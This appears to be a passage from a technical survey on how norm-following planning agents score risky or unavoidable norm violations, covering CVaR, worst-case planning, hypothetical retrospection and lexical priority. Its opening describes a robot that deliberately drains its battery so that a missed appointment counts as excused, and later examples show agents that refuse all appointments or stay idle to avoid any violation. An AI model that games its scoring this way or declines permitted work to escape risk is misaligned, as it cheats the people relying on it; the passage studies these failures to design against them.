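An agent can also escape a norm by making it impossible to keep. Suppose a robot has an appointment, and missing it carries a penalty of 10. The robot lets its battery run down, so it can no longer get there. It receives the penalty if all violations count, but not if the scoring excuses unavoidable ones, because by the time of the appointment the robot has no way to attend.

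Whether the robot gains by doing this depends on what else is at stake. Let $k$ be the cost of keeping the appointment, such as the other work it has to give up, and $e$ the cost of running down the battery. Let $w$ be the penalty for missing the appointment, and $x$ the share of that penalty that the scoring excuses when the violation is unavoidable. Creating the conflict is the cheapest option when

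$$e+(1-x)\,w\;<\;\min(k,w)$$

With $k=4$, $e=1$ and $w=10$:

| Option | All violations count ($x=0$) | Unavoidable violations excused ($x=1$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the appointment | 4 | 4 |
| Miss it with a charged battery | 10 | 10 |
| Run down the battery | 11 | 1 |

If all violations count, the robot can never lose less by running down its battery than by openly missing the appointment. With these numbers, it starts to gain from running down the battery once the scoring removes more than 70% of the penalty.

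Some learning methods excuse certain norm violations. Neufeld's 2022 method, for example, excuses violating a weaker norm when a stronger one overrides it. Alcaraz also notes that an agent in Neufeld's work violated norms in deadlocks it could have avoided. A similar incentive arises when only the first breach of a norm counts, because after an early breach, later ones carry no further penalty.

Counting a truly unavoidable violation does not change which policy a planner chooses, because it adds the same penalty to every policy being compared, though penalising an agent for something it can't help may seem unfair. Excusing such violations can change the choice if the agent can influence which violations become unavoidable.

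### Marcus on avoiding dilemmas

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus reached a related conclusion about people in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), where she argued that moral dilemmas are real. Greenspan (1983) illustrates the view with a doctor who ought to save each of two patients in equal need but can't save both.

Many philosophers took such cases as evidence that the moral rules were inconsistent. Marcus replied that rules are consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains. The doctor's rules pass this test because in some possible world only one patient falls ill at a time. She concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions to minimise such conflicts.

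A robot that minimises expected violation costs follows a version of this principle without further instructions if all violations count. It charges its battery because an empty one would lead to a violation later. If the scoring excuses unavoidable violations, the robot no longer has that reason to charge.

Philosophers disagree about conflicts that people bring on themselves, for instance by making two promises they know they can't both keep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Donagan accepts that such dilemmas are possible but does not see them as a flaw in moral theory, since the person has already done wrong. Others hold that a moral theory must provide guidance on what to do now, however people got into the situation. Thomas Hill writes that morality requires people to act rightly "from that point on".

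The robot should have a reason not to run down its battery and, once the battery is nearly empty, a reason to call ahead and cancel. A contrary-to-duty norm can supply the second reason by adding a separate penalty for failing to call.

### Charging for the cause of a conflict

One can also charge the agent at the moment it causes the conflict. Let $m(s)$ be the lowest expected violation cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $c(s,a)$ the expected violation cost of the current step. The charge for an action is the expected cost that it adds to what was already unavoidable:

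$$g(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,m(s')-m(s)$$

While the battery is charged, the robot can keep its appointment, so $m=0$. Running the battery down raises $m$ to 10, and the robot immediately receives a penalty of 10. When it later misses the appointment, $c$ is 10 but $m$ falls from 10 to 0, so it receives no further penalty.

This also separates negligence from bad luck. If every policy has a 5% chance of a battery fault that makes the robot miss the appointment, the expected penalty of 0.5 is unavoidable and doesn't count against the robot. If the robot drives so fast that the chance rises to 20%, the expected penalty is 2, and the excess of $2-0.5=1.5$ counts against it. Under Alcaraz's cruder test, an agent is fully responsible whether an action raises the probability of an exception by one percentage point or by 90. Learned values also contain small errors, which could make an agent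 seem responsible when two actions are equally good.

For runs that end, without discounting, the expected charges of a policy $\pi$ add up to

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t g(s_t,a_t)\Big]=C^{\pi}(s_0)-m(s_0)$$

Here $C^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the policy's total expected violation penalty from the starting state. Since $m(s_0)$ is the same for every policy, this method ranks policies exactly as if all violations counted. A planner that counts every violation therefore needs no extra penalty for causing a conflict, and adding one would count the same harm twice. The separate penalties help explain which action was at fault. They may also help a learning agent by penalizing it sooner, but calculating them requires the transition probabilities or a good estimate of $m$.

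Neither method stops the robot from refusing all appointments. With a 5% chance of a fault, each appointment it accepts carries an expected violation penalty of 0.5, while refusing carries none. A robot that only minimises violations would therefore accept none and satisfy the norm about keeping appointments vacuously. The engineer has to give the robot a reason to accept appointments, such as a reward for each one it keeps that outweighs both this risk and the effort of getting there.

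## Choosing between violations when the risks differ, 2023 to 2026

Most planners for norms compare policies by their expected penalty. On this basis the hospital robot takes the crowded corridor, where the expected penalty is 5. An engineer who accepts all the norms and weights might still object, because the actual penalty in the corridor is either 0 or 500. Several other ways of scoring risk lead to different choices.

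### Four ways to score an uncertain penalty

Let $C$ be the total penalty of a run, which depends on chance. A planner can compare policies by:

- the expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]$
- the worst case, meaning the highest penalty that has any chance of occurring
- a limit on the probability of violation, as in Guo and Zavlanos's planner, which picks the cheapest policy within the limit
- the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average penalty over the worst fraction $p$ of outcomes

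Wongpiromsarn gives a formula for CVaR that also works when the penalty takes only a few separate values. Written for the worst fraction $p$, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(C)=\min_{\beta}\Big\{\beta+\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\beta,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best $\beta$ is the penalty at which the worst fraction $p$ of outcomes begins, known as the value at risk (VaR). With $p=1$, CVaR is the expected penalty, so the planning equations in *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) reduce to the ordinary ones. As $p$ shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst case.

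The hospital robot's options score as follows:

| Criterion | Quiet route | Crowded route | Waiting | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 6.05 | 5 | 10 | Crowded route |
| Worst case | 506 | 500 | 10 | Waiting |
| Collision probability of at most 0.001, then expected cost | 6.05 | ruled out | 10 | Quiet route |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 7 | 100 | 10 | Quiet route |

Oddly, ranking the routes by their worst case puts the crowded one above the quiet one, although the robot is 100 times as likely to hit someone on the crowded route. This is because a collision on the quiet route comes on top of six steps in the ward. If the robot couldn't wait, a worst-case planner would choose the crowded route.

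A probability limit ignores severity, so a light bump and a fatal crash count the same. VaR has the same problem. At the 5% level, the VaR of the crowded route is 0, because 99% of runs there have no penalty. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) builds VaR into signal temporal logic formulas for a robot whose position is uncertain. In that formulation, a requirement on VaR is equivalent to a probability limit.

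### How the choice moves with the worst fraction

On the crowded route, collisions make up 0.01 of all runs and therefore a fifth of the worst 5%, so the CVaR is $0.2\times500=100$. On the quiet route they make up 0.002 of the worst 5%, which adds 1 to the 6 for the ward. For other fractions, the scores are

$$\text{quiet: } 6+\frac{0.05}{p},\qquad \text{crowded: } \frac{5}{p},\qquad \text{waiting: } 10$$

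as long as $p$ is at least 0.01. Below that, every run in the worst fraction of the crowded route is a collision, and its score stays at 500.

| Worst fraction | Quiet route | Crowded route | Waiting | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.05 | 5 | 10 | Crowded route |
| 0.9 | 6.06 | 5.56 | 10 | Crowded route |
| 0.5 | 6.10 | 10 | 10 | Quiet route |
| 0.05 | 7 | 100 | 10 | Quiet route |
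| 0.01 | 11 | 500 | 10 | Waiting |

The quiet route becomes the best choice when the fraction falls below about 0.825, and waiting does when it falls below 0.0125.

An expected-cost planner gets the same scores if its collision weight is $500/p$, which is 10,000 when the fraction $p$ is 0.05. So in this example CVaR amounts to a heavier penalty for collisions. The scores stop matching when the collision probability exceeds $p$. Over the worst 5%, a route with a collision probability of 0.05 and one with 0.5 both score 500, so the robot has no reason to prefer the safer one. Their expected costs would differ, at 25 and 250. A known remedy is to minimise CVaR first and then pick the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that tie. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) lists this remedy among earlier work.

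### A car passing pedestrians

Wongpiromsarn works through a case where caution changes how other people behave. A driverless car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.001 probability that one of them will step into the road whatever the car does. If the car slows, others may think it is letting them cross. The penalty for a collision is the square of the car's speed at impact.

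| Action | Probability of a collision | Penalty if it happens | Expected penalty | Other rules broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow down gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | holds up traffic slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | holds up traffic, uncomfortable |
| Swerve by a metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | leaves its lane |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and keeping to the lane ranks second. If the engineer accepts a collision probability of 0.001, the car keeps going. If the limit is stricter, the car stops. It swerves instead if the engineer also tolerates a metre outside the lane. If the engineer uses the worst case and accepts penalties of up to 175, the car slows down gently, because keeping going could lead to a penalty of 225.

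Judging by the worst case favors slowing down, even though that makes a collision ten times as likely and only somewhat less severe, which is a good argument against this criterion. The choice in this example also depends heavily on how much risk the engineer accepts. If the engineer accepts none, expected cost, the worst case and CVaR all make the car stop.

### Planning with CVaR

Expected costs are easy to plan with because a planner can add up the steps one at a time. CVaR over a whole run lacks this property. Suppose a robot has two errands. On the first, it has a 0.1 chance of a penalty of 100, which it can't influence. On the second, it can take a cautious route with a certain penalty of 3 or a risky one with a 0.1 chance of a penalty of 20. The engineer scores the worst 20% of runs:

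| Second errand | CVaR |
| --- | --- |
| Always cautious | 53 |
| Always risky | 60 |
| Cautious after a clean first errand, risky after a penalty | 52.5 |

A run with a penalty of 100 is already in the worst fifth, so from then on only the expected extra penalty matters, and the risky route is better because it adds 2 on average instead of 3. After a clean first errand, the risky route is worse because it would put many penalties of 20 into the worst fifth. The best policy therefore depends on the penalties so far, even though they don't affect what can happen next. This is disturbing in a norm-following robot, because it becomes more willing to take risks after it has done harm.

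The planner can handle this by including the running total in the state. It fixes a value of $\beta$ in the CVaR formula, finds the policy that minimises the expected excess over $\beta$, and repeats this for other values of $\beta$. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) likewise defines a separate value function for each value of such a parameter. For the hospital robot, whose penalties can reach 506, including the running total could multiply the size of the product MDP by several hundred.

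Plans can also become inconsistent over time. Suppose the robot with two errands has just received the penalty of 100 and computes the CVaR of what remains. The CVaR is 3 for the cautious route and $0.1\times20/0.2=10$ for the risky one, so the robot takes the cautious route and abandons its original plan.

Nested CVaR avoids this by applying the measure again at every step, to the score of whatever may follow. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) relies on an earlier proof that, under nested CVaR, a single policy with one fixed action per state is best from every state. CVaR over the whole run does not guarantee this. But with nested CVaR, caution compounds from step to step. Suppose the crowded corridor is busy with probability 0.1, and the robot hits someone with probability 0.1 if it is. The overall risk is still 0.01,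 and the CVaR of the whole run over the worst 5% is still 100. Nested CVaR gives 500, because collisions make up all of the worst 5% of outcomes in a busy corridor, and busy corridors make up all of the worst 5% of what the robot may find when it starts at the door. The robot's caution therefore depends on how finely the engineer divides the journey into steps.

A shortcut that needs less computation is to apply CVaR to the cost of each step and add up the results as usual, so that existing planners work unchanged. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) does this for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. According to its conclusion, the method may underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs at different times are strongly correlated.

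With several norms, the engineer must also choose between limiting the CVaR of the total and limiting a CVaR for each norm. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) uses a separate limit for each kind of cost. Suppose a robot breaks each of two norms with probability 0.05, at a penalty of 100 per breach. Each norm's CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is 100. The CVaR of the total is 200 if both breaches always happen in the same runs and 100 if they never do. Separate limits can't distinguish these two policies. The sum of the separate CVaRs is never less than the CVaR of the total, because CVaR is subadditive. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) lists this property as one of CVaR's advantages.

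### Risk measures and temporal logic

In a product MDP, violating a temporal formula means reaching certain states, so in principle CVaR applies directly to norms. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, studied CVaR for reaching states and for long-run averages. They combined limits on CVaR with limits on VaR and expected value, and worked out how much memory and randomness the policies need. CVaR can be much harder to handle for accumulated totals. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) reduces a long-standing problem about number sequences to deciding whether a policy can push CVaR past a threshold. The proof involves totals that can fall as well as rise, so it does not show whether the problem is as hard for penalties, which only add up.

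CVaR adds little for a single norm with one fixed penalty. It equals the penalty times the probability of violation divided by $p$, capped at the penalty, so it ranks policies by probability alone. It becomes useful when penalties vary in size.

Not everything that researchers call risk-aware is risk-averse. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan for a car that has to turn left at a junction. Their formula requires the car to reach its target eventually, wait for a green light, avoid other vehicles and stay on the road. They object to maximising the probability of satisfying the formula, because it treats a crash like a minor offence and a distant danger like an immediate one. They instead minimise

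$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(z_t)\Big]$$

where $c(z_t)$ is the severity of being in state $z_t$ of the product MDP. A linear program finds the policy, and they tested it on three traffic scenarios in the driving simulator Carla. Their measure accounts for severity and timing, but it is still an expected cost.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives every rule in a ranked list its own risk measure. It describes a policy by a few parameters and divides the range of their possible values into boxes. The algorithm evaluates the risk at the centre of each box, uses a known bound on how quickly the risk can change to discard boxes that can't contain the best policy, and splits the widest of the others. It handles the rules in order of priority and can stop at any time with a guaranteed bound on how far its answer is from the best. The tests include a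 car merging onto a motorway, with CVaR as the risk measure for collisions, rear braking, following distance and comfort. The method needs no MDP, so it avoids the running total. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so the method is a poor fit for a policy with a separate action in each of thousands of states.

### Emergency plans for the worst case

A planner may also have no probabilities at all. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has finished training when somebody adds a norm. Once the agent breaks it, their program repairs the policy from that time $t$ onwards by minimising

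$$\max_{\sigma}\ \sum_{t'>t}p(\Phi,s_{t'},t')$$

Here $\sigma$ ranges over every course of events that the new policy allows, and $p(\Phi,s_{t'},t')$ is the penalty for violating norm $\Phi$ in state $s_{t'}$. When several policies tie, the program picks the one closest to what the agent learned.

Finding a plan that works whatever happens is extremely hard in general, so the program plans only $k$ steps ahead and then plans again. It uses answer set programming, in which an engineer writes logical rules and a solver finds the solutions that satisfy them at the lowest penalty. One part of the program generates a sequence of actions, and another checks it against every possible move by the environment. To save time, the program considers only the cells within a certain radius of the agent.

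A strict worst-case plan can leave the agent stuck. In their game Gardener, an agent crosses a grid without stepping on plants or frogs, and the frogs move as they like, so the safest plan may be never to reach the target. The experiments therefore used a variant that subtracts the worst-case penalty from the expected reward. These are results for grids of 100 by 100 cells with 250 plants and 250 frogs:

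| Steps planned ahead | Radius | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Average time per step | Start-up time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | – | 4.00 | 2.80 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| 1 | 3 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.28 s | 0.36 s |
| 4 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.47 s | 1.4 s |
| 6 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.4 s | 3.5 s |
| 6 | 5 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 6.5 s | 55 s |

Planning four steps ahead gives most of the benefit. Following each plan for two steps before making a new one roughly halves the time, with little effect on the number of violations.

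In the largest Pac-Man maze, planning six steps ahead under a norm against eating ghosts cut the number eaten per game from 2.28 to 0.03. The share of games won rose from 81% to 88%, while the average score fell from 2,581 to 2,212. Computing a plan took at most 54 milliseconds on average. Adam and Eiter also applied the method to a network router that stores popular content. Its norms were to drop news after ten time steps and to keep government content for at least 20. In the busiest of five scenarios, violations of the news norm fell from 2,352 to 128 and violations of the government norm fell from 99 to 0. In another scenario, violations of the government norm fell only from 95 to 88, because more priority content arrived than the router could hold.

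These are large improvements over agents that knew nothing of the norms, but the experiments don't compare worst-case planning with minimising the expected penalty, so they can't show which works better. The strict definition would also be little help to the hospital robot in a busy building, where every route has nearly the same worst case. With a short horizon, the robot can also miss some dangers, such as a crowd seven steps away when it plans only six steps ahead.

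### Defending a choice after each outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a method called hypothetical retrospection, which judges a risky choice by imagining each way it could turn out and asking whether one could still defend the choice, given what one knew at the time. In one of his examples, someone chooses between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads. Tossing the coin is the right choice because someone who loses can still say that the chance was worth taking, while someone who took the apple has passed up a good chance of something far better.

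Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turn the idea into a program. Every outcome of every action yields an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for one action defeats an argument for another if, according to some moral principle:

1. the other outcome violated the principle and this one did not, and
2. the other action was more likely to violate it.

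The second condition distinguishes bad luck from a bad decision. The program chooses an action that is defensible after every outcome. If there is no such action, it chooses the one most likely to be defensible once the outcome is known.

Their test case is a library system that knows which book all the other students on a course have borrowed. Recommending it would raise a late student's chance of passing a test from 0.3 to 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the others find out their data was used. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth −1, the system recommends the book. If discovery is worth −5, the expected value of recommending it drops to 0.29, just below the 0.3 for saying nothing, so the system stays silent. It also stays silent if it has a rule against misusing data as well as the original aim of helping the student pass, because the rule defeats every argument for recommending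 the book, while silence remains defensible in the 30% of cases where the student passes anyway.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend this to sequences of actions. Their multi-moral MDP replaces the reward with a set of moral theories, which the user can rank or leave equal. The non-acceptability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h)\cdot|\mathcal{X}(\pi,h)|$$

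where $h$ is a possible course of events, $P(h)$ its probability and $\mathcal{X}(\pi,h)$ the set of objections to the policy after $h$. A higher-ranked theory that favours $\pi$ cancels objections from the theories below it. The planner searches for policies that no other policy beats on every consideration and then picks the one with the lowest non-acceptability.

If the only theory is to minimise the expected penalty, this method adds nothing. The policy with the lowest expected penalty never meets the second condition for an objection, so its non-acceptability is zero and the hospital robot takes the crowded corridor. Now suppose there are two equally ranked theories, one against hitting people and one that counts the penalties for lateness and the ward. The crowded route meets objections only after a collision:

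| Option | Objections about collisions | Objections about lateness and the ward | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet route | 1, with probability 0.0001 | 2, always | 2.0001 |
| Crowded route | 2, with probability 0.01 | none | 0.02 |
| Waiting | none | 4, always | 4 |

The robot takes the crowded route again, and would do so even if a collision were certain to kill. The count depends on how many objections there are and how likely each one is, but it doesn't give an objection about an injury more weight than one about noise. If the theory against collisions is ranked first, the robot waits, as it always has under a strict priority.

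### The lost insulin

Kolker and colleagues' main example is an old ethical puzzle. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In their version, new supplies arrive in 200 minutes, and each step lasts ten minutes. Without insulin, Hal dies with probability 0.6 at each step and Carla with probability 0.1. Hal has a 0.2 chance of getting caught on his way to her house. He can leave money to compensate her.

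| Moral theories | Policy | Non-acceptability | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 | 52 ms |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 | 53 ms |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 | 66 ms |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 | 70 ms |
| Hal's welfare first, plus a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 77 ms |

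Kolker and colleagues interpret the last figure as a sign that compensation makes the theft easier to defend. Their table doesn't support this, because that run also ranks Hal above Carla, which by itself brings non-acceptability down to zero. The case is also easier than it looks, because with these probabilities Hal has only about a 1 in 90 million chance of surviving until the delivery if he waits.

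The problem has just 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner examined 84% of them. A policy can lead to exponentially many sequences of events, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The method provides reasons that a person could check, such as which outcome gives rise to which objection, whereas an expected cost of 6.05 would have to be broken down to provide them.

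### Whether risk aversion counts severity twice

A collision already has a weight of 500. CVaR over the worst 5% multiplies its influence by 20, which arguably counts its severity twice.

Whether the weight already includes an attitude to risk depends on where it came from. Suppose the engineer asked hospital staff what chance of a collision they would accept to spare patients one step of noise, and they answered 1 in 500. The weight then already includes their caution about risk, and adding CVaR would count it twice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined utility by such choices in the 1940s. If the staff instead judged that one collision is as bad as 500 steps of noise, with no chance involved, the weight does not reflect their attitude to risk.

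The best argument for using expected cost comes from considering many deliveries. Over a million deliveries, robots on the crowded route would hit about 10,000 people. On the quiet route they would hit about 100 and spend six million steps in the ward. If hitting a person is weighted 500 times as heavily as a step in the ward, the crowded route still has the lower total, 5 million against 6.05 million. Anyone appalled by this result has reason to think the weight is too low, since chance has little effect on the totals over so many deliveries.

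Lara Buchak defends risk aversion in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that how much people value outcomes and how likely they think them leaves something open, namely how far a chance of doing better makes up for a risk of doing worse. With utilities $u_1\le\dots\le u_n$ from worst to best, her risk-weighted expected utility is

$$u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(\Pr(u\ge u_i)\big)\,(u_i-u_{i-1})$$

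The sum starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(q)=q$, the result is ordinary expected utility. With the cautious function $r(q)=q^2$, the hospital robot's penalties become 6.10 for the quiet route, 9.95 for the crowded one and 10 for waiting, so the robot takes the quiet route. CVaR has the same form, with $r(q)=\max(0,\,1-(1-q)/p)$.

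Some choices that no set of weights can explain support Buchak's position. In the example with two errands, an earlier penalty of 100 adds the same amount to both routes, so an expected-cost planner makes the same choice after it as before, whatever the weights. The economist Maurice Allais described a similar pattern in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utilities for these sums fit both preferences. Buchak has also argued that someone who takes risks on behalf of others, without knowing their attitudes to risk, should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. This applies to the people in the hospital corridor, whose attitudes are unknown.

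One critic, Richard Pettigrew, suggests describing outcomes more fully, so that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just ending up with nothing. Expected utility can then fit Allais's pattern. This is natural for norms, since hitting someone when a safer route was open seems worse than an unavoidable accident. But with enough redescription, expected utility can fit any behaviour. Other critics point to plans that an agent later abandons, as the robot with two errands did.

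Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that risk-weighting loses much of its effect once one considers a choice together with all the other risks in a person's life. The hospital robot shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the engineer applies CVaR to the total penalty of many independent deliveries instead of one. The approximate scores per delivery, over the worst 5%, are:

| Deliveries scored together | Quiet route | Crowded route | Choice |
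| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 100 | Quiet route |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 8.5 | Quiet route |
| 10,000 | 6.17 | 6.05 | Crowded route |

Good and bad luck average out over many deliveries, so the same measure, fraction and weights eventually send the robot back into the crowd. There is a sound reason to score each delivery separately, since the deliveries put different people at risk and a person whom the robot injures does not benefit from its having missed thousands of others. But for a single delivery with rare collisions, a weight of 10,000 leads to the same choice as CVaR, needs no running total and never makes the robot take more risks after an accident. An engineer who wants a more cautious robot would usually do better to raise the weight.

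## Strict priority where some risk is unavoidable, and its relaxation by 2026

Raising the weight on collisions makes a robot gradually more cautious. Strictly ranking collisions first goes further than any fixed weight, and in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues objected that it goes too far. They compare two policies for a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions: the car either takes its user to their destination or ignores the user and stays in the garage. Driving always carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, the strict ranking keeps the car parked, however small the risk and however important the journey.

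The hospital robot likewise waited when avoiding collisions ranked first, because even the quiet route had a 0.0001 probability of a collision. In an actual experiment, Neufeld's Pac-Man agent with ranked values stayed at its starting position in the larger maze, probably for the same reason, although errors in its estimates may also have contributed.

The problem remains when no option is perfectly safe. Suppose the probability that someone trips over a waiting robot is 0.00011 per delivery, and the hospital counts this as the robot striking them. The quiet route is now safer than waiting by one in 100,000, so the robot makes the delivery. It does so only because of that tiny difference in risk, and the medicine still has no influence on the choice.

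### Absolute duties and small risks

Philosophers have had a similar debate about absolute duties, such as a duty never to kill an innocent person whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what such a duty requires of someone who can't tell whether an action would breach it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the question to every theory in which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He describes three possible answers:

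- Any risk of a breach rules an action out. This forbids far too much. Almost anything a person does might break a promise they made years ago and forgot.
- Only a certain breach rules an action out. The duty then hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. The hospital robot could drive into a crowd with a 99% chance of hitting someone, provided enough depended on the delivery.
- A risk above some threshold rules an action out, and smaller risks can be worth taking.

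The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports two objections to the threshold. The first is that any particular number seems arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to choose 0.1% over 0.2%. The second comes from an example by Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Under the marksman's moral theory, he should shoot a skier who means to kill, but he is absolutely forbidden to shoot one who is unaware of the danger. He doesn't know which kind of skier either one is.

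Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being unaware. The marksman may shoot either skier, but not both, because the chance that at least one is unaware is $1-0.94^2$, or about 11.6%. Judging each shot separately would allow him to shoot both with two bullets, but would still forbid him from hitting both with a single bullet, even though the result is the same.

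Huemer traces the trouble to a principle that thresholds violate. If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it should be right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, because the first cut changes what the second one does. The two shots don't affect each other in this way.

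### Limits for a series of actions and for each person

One reply, which Huemer takes roughly from Patrick Hawley, applies the threshold to all of a person's actions together instead of to each one. The marksman may then shoot one skier but not the other. Huemer objects that this makes criminal courts impossible. Even if each conviction carried only a thousandth of the threshold risk of punishing an innocent person, the combined risk would exceed the threshold after roughly a thousand convictions, and a large country holds millions of trials.

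It is also unclear whose actions should count toward the same limit. If all juries share one limit, every conviction makes the next one harder. If each jury has its own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95%.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed in 2008 to limit the risk to each individual instead. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 6% risk of wrongful death. In Huemer's counterexample, the limit is 10% per person and a soldier can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the man, because his risk is above 10%, but permits destroying a city, because each resident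 of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

The hospital robot would face a milder version of this problem. Suppose the 0.01 risk on the crowded route is spread equally over 100 people, while the 0.0001 risk on the quiet route falls on one night nurse. Each person then faces a risk of 0.0001, so a limit per person treats the routes as equally safe, although the crowded one leads to a hundred times as many injuries on average.

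### Ignoring remote possibilities

Another group of replies keeps the strict order but removes very unlikely outcomes before applying it. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) develops this idea from earlier work by Chad Lee-Stronach. His example is a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, where the chance of a fatal accident is one in ten million. The drive is wrong if preventing deaths has strict priority over preventing headaches, but it is permissible if one may ignore outcomes with a probability below one in five million.

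Whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a pile of ten million pills contains ten poisoned ones, and the rest are painkillers. Handing over a pill at random has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the friend, which is too high to ignore. But if one counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and one may ignore all ten. If one also counts each painkiller separately, every outcome falls below the threshold and nothing remains to base a decision on.

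This problem arises in any MDP. Suppose a planner ignores transitions with a probability below 0.001. If the model treats the crowded corridor as one step, the planner will account for the 0.01 risk of collision. If the model divides the corridor into 20 steps, each has a collision probability of about 0.0005, and the planner ignores them all.

Martin Smith therefore measures remoteness by how much explanation an outcome would need. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not. Smith ranks outcomes by abnormality, with "A or B" as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So when an outcome is divided into smaller ones, at least one of them is no more abnormal than the whole.

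This solves the problem of division, but it makes some odd distinctions. If only one pill in the pile is poisoned, handing over a pill is as likely to kill as the drive, yet one may ignore the risk of the drive and not that of the pill. An MDP represents risk only as probabilities, so an engineer would also have to add a judgement of abnormality for every outcome.

Huemer prefers to give up strict priority. If a breach that is sure to happen has a finite weight $W$, a breach with probability $p$ has a weight of $pW$, which is how a planner that minimises expected cost already works. The encyclopedia describes a way to keep part of the absolutist view by capping the total value of the lesser considerations. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, no number of lives saved justifies a killing that is sure to happen, but a large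 enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. The drawback for norms is that a robot whose total noise penalty is capped has less and less reason to be quiet as it approaches the cap.

### Slack in the ranking

By 2015, MDP planners also had a way to relax strict priority. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* argues that a strict order is too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk in return for a large cost reduction. Its planner allows slack, which is the loss on a higher-ranked objective that the user will accept to improve lower-ranked ones. The ranking can also depend on the situation.

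Let $C_1^{\pi}$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ on the top objective, $C_1^{*}$ the lowest such cost that any policy can achieve, and $\delta$ the slack. With two objectives, the aim is

$$\min_{\pi}\ C_2^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_1^{\pi}\le C_1^{*}+\delta$$

With more objectives, the same step repeats down the list. For the hospital robot, the top objective is the probability of striking someone, followed by delivery and then the ward:

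| Slack on the collision probability | Options left after the top norm | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.0001 | waiting | Waiting |
| at least 0.0001 but below 0.01 | waiting, quiet route | Quiet route |
| 0.01 or more | all three | Crowded route |

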